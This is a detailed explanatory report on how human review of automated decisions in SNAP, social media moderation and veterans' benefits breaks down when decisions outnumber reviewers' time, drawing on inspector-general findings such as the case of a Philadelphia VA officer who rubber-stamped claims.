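# Human Review of Automated Decisions in Public Benefits and Content Moderation When Volume Exceeds Reviewers' Time

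## Why review fails when decisions outnumber reviewers

In human review of an automated decision, a person checks what software has decided or proposes to decide about someone else. Benefits agencies rely on it when software flags a claim as an overpayment or calculates how many hours of home care a disabled person will get. Social media companies rely on it when software marks a post as a scam or an account as fake. The software may be anything from a fixed set of rules to a large language model, and the reviewer may be a caseworker, clinician, adjudicator or content moderator. The check always depends on the reviewer having time to look at the documents, records or posts behind the decision, but software can produce decisions much faster than people can read that material.

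### What a reviewer checks

A benefits caseworker decides whether a person qualifies for a program and how much they should receive. In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food aid that states administer, the caseworker establishes who lives in the household, what they earn and which expenses count, then checks the application against pay stubs and other records. Before stopping a payment, the caseworker also has to find out whether the household's circumstances changed or a record is out of date. Slightly different income figures on two aid applications can get an eligible person removed from a program, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

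A caseworker must do more to reclaim money. They must show that the agency overpaid, by how much, and, if the agency alleges fraud, that the claimant meant to deceive it. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a guide to human oversight in public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) write that software handles questions of intent and need badly because it uses only a limited set of facts and cannot adapt to situations outside its model.

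A moderator reads the post or watches the video and decides whether it breaks the platform's rules. The decision depends heavily on context, since the same slur may be abuse in one post and a quotation in a complaint about abuse in another. Before removing an account, a moderator would also want to check its history and whether the owner or an intruder was posting. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the company's AI systems struggle with this kind of nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should have stayed up.

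### Four arrangements

Human reviewers can act at different points in the process, or the system can decide without them. Meta said in June 2026 that AI did half of its content review and that the share would grow by the end of the year (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). The plain reading of that figure is that no moderator looks at that half before the decision takes effect.

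In other systems, the software recommends and a person approves. Michigan's food aid agency uses a tool called MiCARA, which combines AI with rules-based indicators to check SNAP cases for errors and inconsistencies before staff approve them. The tool does not act on its own, and the state says the eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that MiCARA carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 per case. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly, so outsiders cannot tell how much time specialists spend on false alarms. The American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch has asked for evidence that the tool works, especially on complicated applications and those from second-language speakers, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of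 Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out that some staff who approve decisions under this arrangement can reject the software's answer entirely, while others can only adjust it within a margin or must justify any departure from it.

Under a third arrangement, a person reviews the decision only on appeal. Michigan's unemployment agency ran its fraud system this way after 2013. The law professor Michele Gilman said in States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) that claimants could get a person to review their case only by appealing and appearing before an administrative law judge, who then faced a determination nobody could explain.

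Lastly, a person may audit a sample of decisions afterwards. SNAP's payment error rate, which was 10.62 percent nationally in fiscal year 2025, comes from re-examining sampled cases. An audit lets the agency estimate how often it pays the wrong amount, but it does not help a household whose case falls outside the sample.

Nevada's food aid agency bought a model that gives each potential error a risk score, so that workers can start with the cases most likely to contain a mistake. If time runs out, low-scoring cases may get no attention from a caseworker.

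### The capacity arithmetic

Suppose R reviewers each have H minutes a day for reviewing and N decisions arrive each day. The time available per decision is

R × H / N

If a proper reading takes *t* minutes, the office's review capacity is R × H / *t* files a day.

An office with 12 reviewers, each working 360 minutes a day, has 4,320 minutes of review time, enough for 216 files at 20 minutes each. If 2,000 decisions arrive each day, the office can spend about 2.2 minutes on each one, keep to 20 minutes and let the queue grow by 1,784 files a day, or review 216 and let the other 1,784 through unread. Reviewing all 2,000 at 20 minutes each would take 112 reviewers. The table shows results for different numbers of arrivals with the same 12 reviewers.

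| Decisions a day | Minutes each, if every file gets a look | Daily growth of the queue at 20 minutes each | Share unread, if the office allows no queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 500 | 8.6 | 284 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 784 | 78% |
| 2,000 | 2.2 | 1,784 | 89% |

At 2,000 arrivals a day, the queue holds 8,920 files after one working week, and the 12 reviewers would need more than eight further weeks to clear them even if nothing new came in. An agent-generated backlog is a queue like this, which grows because software produces items for human review faster than people can review them. The name refers to AI agents, but a plain rules engine can also create such a backlog.

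Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, make the same comparison for software teams whose reviewers approve code written by AI agents. They compare how fast decisions arrive with how fast a person can verify them, and argue that past some ratio, review changes in kind instead of gradually getting worse. The reviewer stops judging the code and approves it based on a proxy, such as passing automated tests. Their argument is conceptual and offers no data, and they say it doesn't require measuring where the threshold lies. A benefits office would need that measurement, because ten minutes with a file may be enough to catch a misread pay stub, and a manager cannot plan staffing around an unknown threshold. Their account is still convincing for extreme workloads, since in 2.2 minutes a caseworker can do little more than read a summary screen and press a button.

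Averages hide the differences between files. If 1,900 of the 2,000 decisions are so simple that one minute settles each, the 12 reviewers have 2,420 minutes left for the remaining 100, or about 24 minutes each, and the shortage disappears. Michigan and Nevada are both counting on a similar approach. David Knezek, the chief operating officer of Michigan's health department, told state senators that staff could review only a relatively small number of cases by hand and that the AI reader would scan every case and pick out the most likely errors. This works if the cases are sorted correctly. A wrong decision sorted into the simple pile goes out after a one-minute review, and the office has no spare reviewers to find out how often that happens. Romanchuk and Bondar add that each extra automated check gives the reviewer another easy signal to rely on, but no more time for the file itself.

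Reviewers need more than time to check a decision. De Liban, who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that cut home care hours, told Axios that for more than a year and a half after the state began using the algorithm, nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked. A reviewer in that position could spend all day on a file and still be unable to check how the algorithm had reached its figure.

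### Rubber-stamping, automation bias and the override rate

Rubber-stamping means approving a decision without examining the file. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. The two can look the same from outside, but they need different remedies. A shortage of time is enough to cause rubber-stamping, so adding reviewers would reduce it. A reviewer with automation bias may defer to the software even with the file open and 20 minutes to read it.

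Managers often judge reviewers' work by the override rate, the share of system outputs that reviewers change, but this rate can be very misleading. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 decisions are wrong, and that the 12 reviewers read a random 216 files, catch every mistake in them and approve the rest unread. They will correct about 11 decisions, for an override rate of roughly 0.5 percent. A manager who saw only that figure could conclude that the software was nearly perfect, even though about 89 wrong decisions went out that day.

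Changes in the rate are more useful than its level. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want senior staff to investigate any sudden drop. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper on the oversight of AI agents, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest tracking review time as well. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer as the work grows more complex, reviewers may be paying less attention. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such tracking is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to adjust their behavior to look good on the metric.

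### Why managers choose the shorter check

An office choosing among the options in the table will often take the 2.2 minutes, because delays are easier to see than missed errors. Claimants waiting for food money telephone, and the agency keeps a count of late cases that its funders can read. Missed errors usually aren't counted, and may surface only if the person affected appeals. Approval records don't help either because, as Romanchuk and Bondar observe of software teams, an approval leaves the same entry whether the reviewer read carefully or only glanced.

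SNAP is a partial exception to this pattern, because the federal government also measures payment accuracy. *AI Powered SNAP Modernization* (2024), from APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, describes urgent pressure on states over both timeliness and accuracy. That pressure has grown since the tax and spending law of 2025, under which most states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of benefit costs themselves. By the Brookings Institution's count, this could affect as many as 35 states, based on 2025 figures. These states have good reason to pay for careful checking.

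States have good reason to check approvals, at least. The payment error rate covers overpayments and underpayments but not wrongful denials, which states measure separately and which do not affect the new cost-sharing. A hurried approval can therefore cost the state money where a hurried denial does not, an incentive that worries the ACLU in Michigan. Many denials also involve no finding on eligibility. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* reports that agencies turn down one in three applicants because they did not get through the process. A file that ends with a missed interview or a missing document gives a hurried reviewer very little to question.

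Appeals catch only some of this. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban note that claimants often have no lawyer and cannot understand the system they are challenging, and that hearing officers often defer to the software. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, leaves out everyone who gave up before that point.

### What AI agents change

The best-documented failures of review predate AI agents. Most involve rules engines, scoring models or tools that summarize a file, though some involve only pressure on staff to finish cases. An AI agent does more than these tools. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent by a loop in which a language model plans a step, acts through the tools available to it, observes the result and repeats the process. In a benefits office, such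 a system could gather the evidence in a case and draft the decision with little human direction.

The older cases still bear on agents because R × H / N does not depend on the kind of software that produced the N decisions. Agents raise N without raising R. Where staff still had to collect the documents and write the decision, that labor limited N, and an agent removes that limit. Agents may also make a proper reading take longer. Mitchell and colleagues describe overseers who have to follow many intermediate steps that appear faster than anyone can review them, and who drift into "approval fatigue", no longer paying close attention to what they approve. If checking the agent's steps lengthened a reading from 20 minutes to 30, the 12 reviewers could read 144 files a day instead of 216.

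The number of decisions in US benefits programs is about to rise because SNAP and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, will introduce stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks in 2027. A policy analyst told Axios that some of this work is going to AI instead of government workers.

R is falling on the platforms. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes cuts among TikTok's moderators as the company moves to AI-first moderation. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) reproduces a Guardian passage in which a Meta employee describes "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their people. Meta answers that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content, and found 10 percent more actual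 violations. That improvement weakens the case for having a person review every post, but a 15 percent rise in the number of decisions would bring the number of mistakes back to where it was.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want staff numbers to rise along with algorithmic decisions, and expect the cost to offset some of the hoped-for savings. Agencies that bought the software because they were short of staff will find it hard to fund more reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes limiting the number of decisions instead, citing the research-paper repository arXiv, which in 2026 limited each submitter to two papers a month. A benefits agency cannot limit applications this way, but it could limit how many cases its own software flags or closes in a day.

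## The Philadelphia claims officer who approved 85,300 veterans' claims

In fiscal years 2022 to 2024, one officer at a Philadelphia office of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave final approval to about 85,300 disability claims, roughly 19 times the average for the job. The officer was approving colleagues' work, not the output of an AI system. Even so, the case is the clearest measurement of the effects of hurried approval, because investigators could see which documents the officer had opened and re-examine a random sample of the approvals. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) followed a tip that a manager was letting the officer approve hundreds of decisions a day "blindly".

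### What the last approver has to check

The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), the part of the VA that pays disability compensation, first gathers the evidence for a claim, such as service and medical records. Rating staff then decide whether the veteran is entitled to benefits and write a narrative explaining why. Next, a veterans service representative checks the rating for obvious errors, generates the award and prepares a letter to the veteran. Finally, a senior representative authorizes the award, which releases the money and the letter and usually closes the claim.

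The Philadelphia officer worked at this last step. Authorizers have to confirm that the right person signed the application, that the decision covers every condition the veteran claimed, that the claim date is right and that VBA's computer records are up to date. They cannot confirm most of this from the rating narrative, so they normally also have to open the application, the military separation papers and any form appointing someone to act for the veteran. They do not redo the medical judgment, and VBA pointed out to the inspectors that authorizers have no training in evaluating disabilities.

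### The speed and the errors

| Fiscal year | Claims the officer authorized | Average for other senior representatives | Officer's minutes per claim | National average minutes | Officer's completions as a share of the office's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,448 | 1,222 | 6.3 | 21.7 | 37% |
| 2023 | 39,638 | 1,509 | 3.6 | 20.9 | 56% |
| 2024 | 28,225 | 1,801 | 4.2 | 20.8 | 36% |

Over the three years, the officer averaged 4.7 minutes a claim, while senior representatives elsewhere averaged about 21. At their pace, the same claims would have taken one person about 30,000 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work. Speed explains only part of the 19-fold gap in volume. The average senior representative spent only about 530 hours a year authorizing claims, so most of them presumably spent much of their time on other duties while the officer did little else.

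The timing figures come from VBA, and the inspectors did not verify them. The record of opened documents is stronger evidence. From January through June 2024, the officer authorized about 15,600 decisions and opened about 17,700 documents, 91 percent of them rating narratives. Only 28 were applications, six were separation papers and four were power of attorney forms. For about 300 decisions, the officer opened no documents.

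The inspectors drew a random sample of 32 decisions from those six months and found at least one error in 27. That gives an estimate of about 13,200 faulty decisions out of 15,600, or 84 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 73 to 95 percent. The officer had opened only the narrative in 31 of the 32 cases and had opened nothing in the other.

Only four of the sampled decisions led to an improper payment. In one case, VBA processed an application signed by a private attorney who had no authority to act for the veteran, and overpaid about $14,300. From the four cases, the inspectors estimated $11.8 million in improper payments over the six months, including both overpayments and underpayments. Because the estimate relied on so few cases, they reported its lower bound, $2.2 million.

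Other errors had not changed a payment but still could. For example, no decision addressed one veteran's claim for sleep apnea. More than half of the sampled decisions also had procedural errors, such as a label recording that a veteran had declined a faster process when the veteran had asked for it. A mistake like that distorts VBA's statistics but doesn't affect anyone's benefits. The 84 percent is therefore much higher than the share of sampled veterans who received the wrong amount, which was one in eight.

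The inspectors took no comparable sample from authorizers who worked at the normal pace, so we can't tell how much of the 84 percent was due to haste. Some of the mistakes began with rating staff, and a slower authorizer might have missed a few of them too. The individual cases are better evidence of the effect of haste than the overall rate. For example, a glance at the application would have revealed the missing sleep apnea decision, but the officer had not opened the application.

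### Why managers let it continue

VBA judges the heads of its regional offices partly on how many claims the office completes, and sometimes ties their bonuses to the result. Philadelphia's service center managers had the same target. Although the office had more than 40 other senior representatives, one officer's completions equaled more than 35 percent of its goal every year. The office would have missed its basic goal in all three years without those completions if nobody else had picked up the claims. In 2024, its total, including the officer's claims, was just above the threshold for an "outstanding" rating. An assistant manager wrote to colleagues in October 2023 that replacing the officer would take four people.

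The district office that oversees Philadelphia first asked about the officer's volume of claims in July 2023. The officer's supervisor told an assistant manager not to be concerned, because they could explain it away. In October the district director wrote that it was "not physically possible" to authorize so many claims and do the real job. Another district director called the pace a red flag. The assistant manager told the supervisor that they had both been waiting five years for someone to ask about it.

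The office's executive director replied that the officer mostly handled simple claims, with one to three conditions each, and worked later hours than most of the team. The director also said that the supervisor screened the claims beforehand. About 55 percent of the officer's authorizations in the first half of 2024 did involve three conditions or fewer, but the officer told the inspectors that other claims could have as many as 50. The supervisor said that not every claim was pre-screened, and that colleagues who received screened claims still double-checked them because they could not blame the screening for an error.

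The district director then sent six of the officer's approvals from a single morning, some of them seconds apart. The executive director replied that the officer reviewed claims two at a time, authorized both, and then spent 30 minutes on the next pair. According to the VA Office of Inspector General, the officer completed actions on 27 claims over 78 minutes that morning.

Around October 2023 the service center manager limited the officer to eight to ten authorizations an hour, about half the previous pace. This still left only six to eight minutes for each claim, and the officer did not always keep to the limit. The cap did not show whether the officer was opening the files, since the officer could still have been reading only the narrative, but more slowly. The manager considered the cap effective because the district had been in touch less often. In March 2024 the executive director told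 the manager that the capped rate was still "mathematically and systematically impossible", and the manager answered that necessity outweighed the risk. The inspectors took "necessity" to mean the completion goals. They found no evidence that anyone in the office had discussed with the officer whether the reviews were thorough.

After VBA's headquarters received a complaint in June 2024, its analysts found that the officer was authorizing a decision every one to three minutes. In December, a second team, set up partly to look for practices other offices could copy, concluded that there were none and that the arrangement posed a potential risk. Neither group recommended a remedy or checked which documents the officer had opened, although VBA's claims system held that information.

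### How the officer passed quality review

VBA's quality specialists normally check about three randomly chosen cases a month for each senior representative. Their checklist for authorizers has six main questions, including whether the decision addressed every issue and whether staff updated the computer records correctly. The officer scored about 96.9 percent in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, which met the standard. VBA's analysts said the specialists reviewed less than 1 percent of the officer's work. At three cases a month, the share would have been closer to a tenth of 1 percent.

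The inspectors do not explain how VBA turns checklist answers into a percentage. The method could matter because a score based on individual answers tends to be higher than one based on whole cases, but it probably does not explain the whole gap. If 84 percent of cases had one wrong answer out of six, the officer would still have scored only about 86 percent. A sample this small is unreliable, but it is not biased in the officer's favor.

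The specialists may have missed errors. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Deficiencies in the Quality Review Team Program* (2020) estimated that specialists overlooked mistakes in 35 percent of 28,400 quality reviews in the summer of 2018. Managers also wrongly cancelled about half of the errors that employees contested, and a cancelled error raises the employee's accuracy rate, as the office noted again in 2021. Those findings concern staff who rate claims, not authorizers, so they are only indirect evidence about Philadelphia.

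In NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, Lisa Van Haeren, who directs audits and evaluations for the inspector general, said another difference is that VBA uses a limited checklist to find errors, while her auditors look for any decision that departs from policy or federal law and find a higher error rate.

### The response

VBA agreed to correct the errors the inspectors had identified and to evaluate its controls on unusually fast authorizers. A deputy under secretary also told the inspectors that staff who complete very large volumes should face more quality reviews. VBA aimed to finish the corrections by the end of 2025 and the evaluation by the end of January 2026. The VA Office of Inspector General listed both recommendations as open on its web page for the report.

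The corrections cover 29 claims. The inspectors did not ask VBA to recheck the rest of the 15,600 decisions, or the roughly 70,000 that the officer authorized outside those six months. Most of the estimated 13,200 faulty decisions may therefore stand unless a veteran challenges them or VBA reopens the file. Task & Purpose repeatedly asked the VA whether overpaid veterans would have to repay the money, but the VA did not answer.

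### Production targets in other claims and appeals

Production pressure in veterans' claims extends well beyond Philadelphia. VBA staff told NOTUS in 2026 that they must meet production targets and spend 80 percent of their annual working hours actively on cases. Missing either requirement can lead to a performance plan and then dismissal. An employee who took the government's full 12 weeks of paid parental leave would fall short of the 80 percent.

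VBA has lost 2,400 claims processors under the Trump administration. Over a longer period, claims pending for at least 125 days fell from more than 400,000 in March 2024 to around 70,000. Part of that drop came earlier, as staff hired under the previous administration finished their training, and the VA has since added mandatory overtime and more automation.

The VA says accuracy has improved. According to its public data, about 83 percent of claims are free of error, up from about 79 percent in 2024. Margarita Devlin, who had signed VBA's response on Philadelphia, told Congress that accuracy per issue had reached 93.95 percent, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. The two figures are compatible because a claim can contain several issues. If errors were independent, a claim with three issues, each 94 percent likely to be right,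 would be free of error about 83 percent of the time.

However, the share of claims denied rose from 35 percent in fiscal year 2024 to 39 percent in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to internal data that NOTUS obtained, and the number of pending requests for a second review has doubled since January 2025. Neither change proves that decisions got worse, since the mix of claims may have shifted and more decisions will produce more disputes. But the targets give staff a reason to deny claims hastily, because a denial removes a claim from the backlog just as a grant does, and employees said that an appeal resets the clock.

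Veterans who appeal further reach the Board of Veterans' Appeals, where staff attorneys also work under quotas. Their union, AFGE, says the quota rose from 125 cases a year to 169 in fiscal year 2018, then was 156 cases or 491 issues from 2021 to 2024. A quota of 156 cases a year works out to three a week, or about 13 hours per case for an attorney who takes no leave. At a minute a page, an attorney could read about 800 pages in that time, but some files run to thousands.

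The Board raised the quota again after the VA terminated its union contracts in 2025. In a June 2026 survey of more than 300 Board attorneys, 93 percent said they lacked time for a meaningful review and 97 percent said the standards had made factual or legal errors more likely, according to the Action Network campaign page *Veterans Deserve a Thorough Review of Their Appeals*. The union commissioned the survey while it was fighting the quota, and attorneys' opinions cannot establish how many decisions are wrong. One attorney told NOTUS that attorneys now send a case back as soon as they find one error, without looking for others, so a second mistake can survive the appeal.

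The union has filed a grievance over the standards. According to AFGE Local 17's *Links and Documents for Board Attorneys*, the Board's leaders have refused to restore the earlier agreement on those standards despite a March 2026 federal court order.

Adding quality checks to a quota may not help much. For more than a decade, a separate team of attorneys at the Board reviewed a random 5 to 10 percent of draft opinions and wrote to the judge when they found a legal error. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, 2019) analyzed nearly 600,000 cases and found that the program did not appreciably reduce appeals or reversals. They concluded from internal records that the program was probably designed that way, because meeting the Board's target for "accuracy" conflicted with correcting errors.

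## Machine summaries and drafts in place of the file: veterans' claims and Nevada unemployment appeals

The Philadelphia authorizer approved claims without opening the applications. A more careful reviewer can read everything on the screen and still miss important evidence, even with extra time, if software selected what appears there. The VA uses a summary tool of this kind for disability claims, and the agency grants some death benefits without a reviewer. Nevada has bought a tool for unemployment appeals that also drafts the ruling.

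### What Automated Decision Support shows a claims processor

Automated Decision Support is a summary tool that combines text recognition, language-processing models and a rules engine to find evidence in a veteran's records. VBA first piloted it in 2021, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VBA Uses Automation to Tackle Claims Surge, Augment Workforce*. Paul Shute, a former VA director of benefits automation, told The War Horse that gathering and understanding the evidence takes up far more of the wait than the decision does, which makes such a tool attractive.

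Gatti (2024), who was running VBA's automation office at the time, describes the process in *VBA Automation Helps Serve Veterans More Efficiently & Equitably*. The software first turns the veteran's mailed or uploaded forms into a claim, then checks whether the claim qualifies for automated processing. It excludes conditions that VBA has denied the veteran before, veterans with a dishonorable discharge, and folders with no service treatment records. Claims involving amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) or military sexual trauma go to specialist queues. Unless a claim is for an increased rating, it qualifies only if the tool covers the condition as "presumptive," meaning the VA assumes military service caused it. Claims processors handle everything else in the usual way.

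For a claim that qualifies, the software searches VA medical records and the veteran's claims folder for diagnoses, symptoms and treatment that bear on the rating criteria. It lists the results by relevance and date in a summary document. If it finds enough recent data, it marks the claim ready for decision and sends it to a rating specialist. If not, it orders a medical exam. By April 2024 the tool covered more than 170 diagnostic codes, the numbers that VBA assigns to medical conditions.

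The rating specialist makes the decision but receives some conclusions along with the evidence. Margarita Devlin, the VBA official who defended the system's accuracy to Congress, said that staff see screens marking each element of a claim as "satisfied". One such element might be whether a Navy veteran's ship came within 12 nautical miles of a qualifying area, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026).

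The specialist also remains responsible for whatever the software missed. The summary sheets in VBA's first trial warned that the system had not searched every source and that staff had to check the others by hand. Yet Devlin told the same hearing, MeriTalk reported, that employees now have all the information in front of them "without having to look through thousands of pages of medical records". Both statements can be true only if the summary is nearly complete. Repeating the search by hand would use up much of the time saved by automatic retrieval, which in VBA's testing was 70 minutes a claim for scanned medical images and another ten for structured medical records.

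### The 2023 review of blood-pressure claims

VBA began its trial in December 2021 with claims for a higher rating for high blood pressure, a condition it chose because the rating criteria are objective. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined the trial. The inspectors drew two random samples of 30 from the 183 claims completed by September 2022, one from the first six months and one from the next four. For each sampled claim, they compared the summary sheet with the veteran's records and checked the decision.

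They found that 28 of the 60 sheets had duplicate, incorrect or missing evidence. One sheet listed a blood pressure reading from January 1, 1902, for a veteran born in 1959, and labeled several oxygen saturation levels as blood pressure. A careful reader could catch mistakes like these from the sheet alone.

In another case, nobody could have caught the mistake by rereading the sheet, because the software had left out a blood pressure reading. The sheet showed two readings from the same VA medical center, one of them high enough for an increased rating. The veteran's treatment records contained a third reading from the same day, which was too low for an increase. Specialists have to rate on the predominant reading, the one that is most common or prevailing. This specialist apparently used only the two on the sheet and granted an increase that the full record did not support.

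The inspectors judged 16 of the 60 decisions inaccurate, or 27 percent. They attributed these errors mainly to the automation office's guidance, rather than to the summaries. The guidance departed from VBA's manual on how to identify the predominant reading and on when a claim needs a medical exam. The samples fit that explanation, since deficient sheets rose from 11 in the first to 17 in the second while wrong decisions stayed at eight in each. The inspectors did not sample ordinary claims for comparison, so the 27 percent error rate does not show whether staff did worse with the tool than they would have without it.

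VBA's own checks found almost none of this. Its local quality staff had reported 100 percent accuracy for summary sheets that the inspectors found deficient. A contractor who later reviewed the sheets for VBA found deficiencies in every one examined. VBA had also checked the decision itself in only three of the 183 claims, and found no errors. Even if 27 percent of all the decisions were wrong, a random sample of three would contain no wrong decisions about 39 percent of the time.

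During the trial, VBA revised the search software, and its leaders encouraged the inspectors to look at the newer sheets. The second sample, drawn from those sheets, was worse, but each sample had only 30 claims, so the difference could be chance. VBA also replaced its internal review of the sheets with the contractor's. A VA spokesperson told The War Horse that the department had since made "multiple enhancements", and the inspector general signed off on its progress in December 2025. The 27 percent describes a small prototype for a single condition and should not be applied to the tool VBA uses today.

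Jason Anderson, a claims rater who left in May 2025, told The War Horse that the current tool was "really hit or miss". He said it let him process more claims, but he often had to find what it had overlooked. Raters in the blood-pressure trial had told the inspectors that they risked deciding from the sheet alone, despite the warning on it. The production targets that VBA staff now work under add to that risk, because searching the original records takes time and usually confirms what the summary shows.

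### Death benefits granted without a reviewer

A different VBA system handles claims from the survivors of veterans who died of a service-connected condition, and it can process a claim from application to payment without a person. The software extracts data from documents such as the death certificate and the application, then applies fixed rules. If the claim meets every rule, the system grants it, authorizes the payment and generates the letter. If the claim fails at any stage, the system sends it to VBA staff rather than denying it.

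The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covered about 8,100 automated grants from September 2023 through August 2024. Early tests had suggested that mistakes were more common when high blood pressure contributed to the death, so the inspectors sampled 80 of those cases and 80 others, then weighted the results to represent all the grants.

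| Problem | Cases in the sample of 160 | Estimate for all 8,119 grants |
|---|---|---|
| Decision does not list the evidence as required | 160 | 8,119 |
| Decision lacks the long-form explanation then required | 159 | 8,107 |
| Letter omits findings in the survivor's favor | 145 | 7,166 |
| Internal code sheet lists conditions in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 |
| Wrong payment | 9 | 418 |

The inspectors mostly reported the lower ends of these estimates, including "at least 8,000" decisions or letters with a legal or procedural defect. They reported wrong payments in at least 2 percent of decisions, totaling at least $2.7 million in overpayments and underpayments combined. Their central estimates were about 5 percent and $6.7 million, but these are very imprecise because they rest on nine cases.

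The 8,000 figure counts decisions whose paperwork broke a rule, while the 2 percent figure counts people who received the wrong amount or should have received nothing. In most of the 8,000 decisions, the evidence did support the grant. A typical one listed only the death certificate as evidence and left out whatever had shown that the claimant was the surviving spouse. Because the software fills in the same template each time, a single design fault can appear in thousands of letters. A VBA analyst had reported the omissions in April 2020, and VBA closed the report that month without changing anything. In some of the payment errors, the system had not verified that the claimant was eligible, or had granted benefits for a cause of death unrelated to military service.

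The paperwork still matters to survivors because a widow whose letter omits a favorable finding may not know that she can rely on it. Such a finding, for example that military service caused the death, normally binds VA staff in any later decision on the claim. The order of the code sheet matters much less, and the long-form explanation proved unnecessary, since the VA dropped that requirement in March 2025, the month the inspectors presented their early findings. Staff said that colleagues who processed claims by hand had often used the short form too.

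Four of the 32 claims sampled from the Philadelphia authorizer led to a wrong payment, a higher share than among the claims the software granted. This suggests that removing the reviewer from simple claims can do less damage than keeping a hurried one. It does not show that the software makes better decisions, because the software grants only the claims that fit its rules and leaves the harder ones to people. The national service director of Disabled American Veterans took a similar position in Task & Purpose, supporting rules-based automation as long as human oversight is strong enough to spot errors.

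VBA's oversight was weaker for these claims than for the ones staff process. The checklist for ordinary claims covers the evidence summary, the research behind the decision and the decision itself. The checklist for automated claims covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and been right to grant the benefit, but not whether the letter contained everything the law requires. A reviewer could therefore complete the checklist properly and pass a defective letter.

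VBA argued that the checklists for automated and manual claims should differ because checks on staff look for "human variance", which software does not have. The argument has some merit. A rules engine should treat identical claims identically, so there is little point in checking it for careless slips. But when the rule or template is wrong, checking that the software followed it will not reveal the error. VBA agreed to revise the checklist for automated claims by the end of April 2026 but insisted that it would never mirror the one for manual claims.

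VBA also maintained that its automated decisions comply with all legal requirements, although its quality staff had agreed with the inspectors about the errors. The inspectors had found similar errors in 20 more decisions from the autumn of 2025. VBA promised fuller letters on a new platform by the end of October 2026.

Congress had addressed automation of this kind in the PACT Act of 2022, which expanded benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances. The law required the VA to explain how its technology plans would incorporate several principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that claims processors should keep making the decisions. The VA's plan did not disclose that the system was granting death benefits with no human involvement. VA lawyers had advised that the principles were aspirational and did not bar the department from paying certain survivors automatically.

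### Did automation cause the errors?

In July 2026 a VA technology official, Robert Orifici, told Congress that trained VA staff, not AI or automation, decide every disability claim, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. The death-benefit system doesn't contradict that assurance, which covers disability claims but not survivors' claims. The assurance also doesn't specify how much of the file the employee has seen.

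The VA's average time to process a claim fell from 141 days in January 2025 to 81 in the spring of 2026. The VA also reports better accuracy, and now prefers to measure it by individual medical issue, which gives a higher rate than counting whole claims. Sandra Flint, who oversees VBA's field offices, told Congress that it had moved to the issue-based rate because one mistake makes a whole claim count as wrong, which makes it harder to see where the errors are. That is a fair reason for managers to use the issue-based rate, but a veteran waiting for a correct payment may care more about the rate for whole claims.

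*As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), a Howard Center for Investigative Journalism investigation that Military Times published in November, describes VA employees' complaints about an automated claims tool. They said its mistakes can cause errors and delay or deny benefits. Together with Anderson's account and the 2023 review, this is good evidence that VA's tools make mistakes that end up in claims. It is harder to establish whether automation has made decisions less accurate overall.

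The VA's accuracy figures support a link between automation and errors for only part of the period. Issue-based accuracy was close to 97 percent in spring 2022, when VBA had barely begun to automate. It fell to 90 percent near the end of the Biden administration, when the tool covered more than 170 codes. It then recovered to about 94 percent by spring 2026, even though the Trump administration had increased automation. If the tool were the main cause of errors, accuracy should have kept falling. The tool may still have caused a smaller number of errors that better-trained staff have since offset, and the figures would not show any rise in errors after spring 2026.

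Other changes could explain the decline at least as well. VBA hired about 10,000 people to handle PACT Act claims, and new raters make mistakes while they learn. Thomas (2026) told Congress in *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony from the Government Accountability Office, that the law also made decisions harder, particularly on when payments should start. More recently, VBA has raised mandatory overtime from 20 hours a month to 25 while losing experienced staff. Appeals have increased too, but Devlin said the share of decisions veterans appeal has held steady at around 11 percent.

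All the accuracy figures come from the VA's own quality reviews. They should be treated with caution, because in the blood-pressure trial VBA's reviewers gave full marks to summaries with missing readings. A better test would be to withhold the summary from a random half of the eligible claims, then have people who had read the whole file check the decisions in both groups. Without such a test, nobody can separate the tool's effect from those of new staff, new law and production targets.

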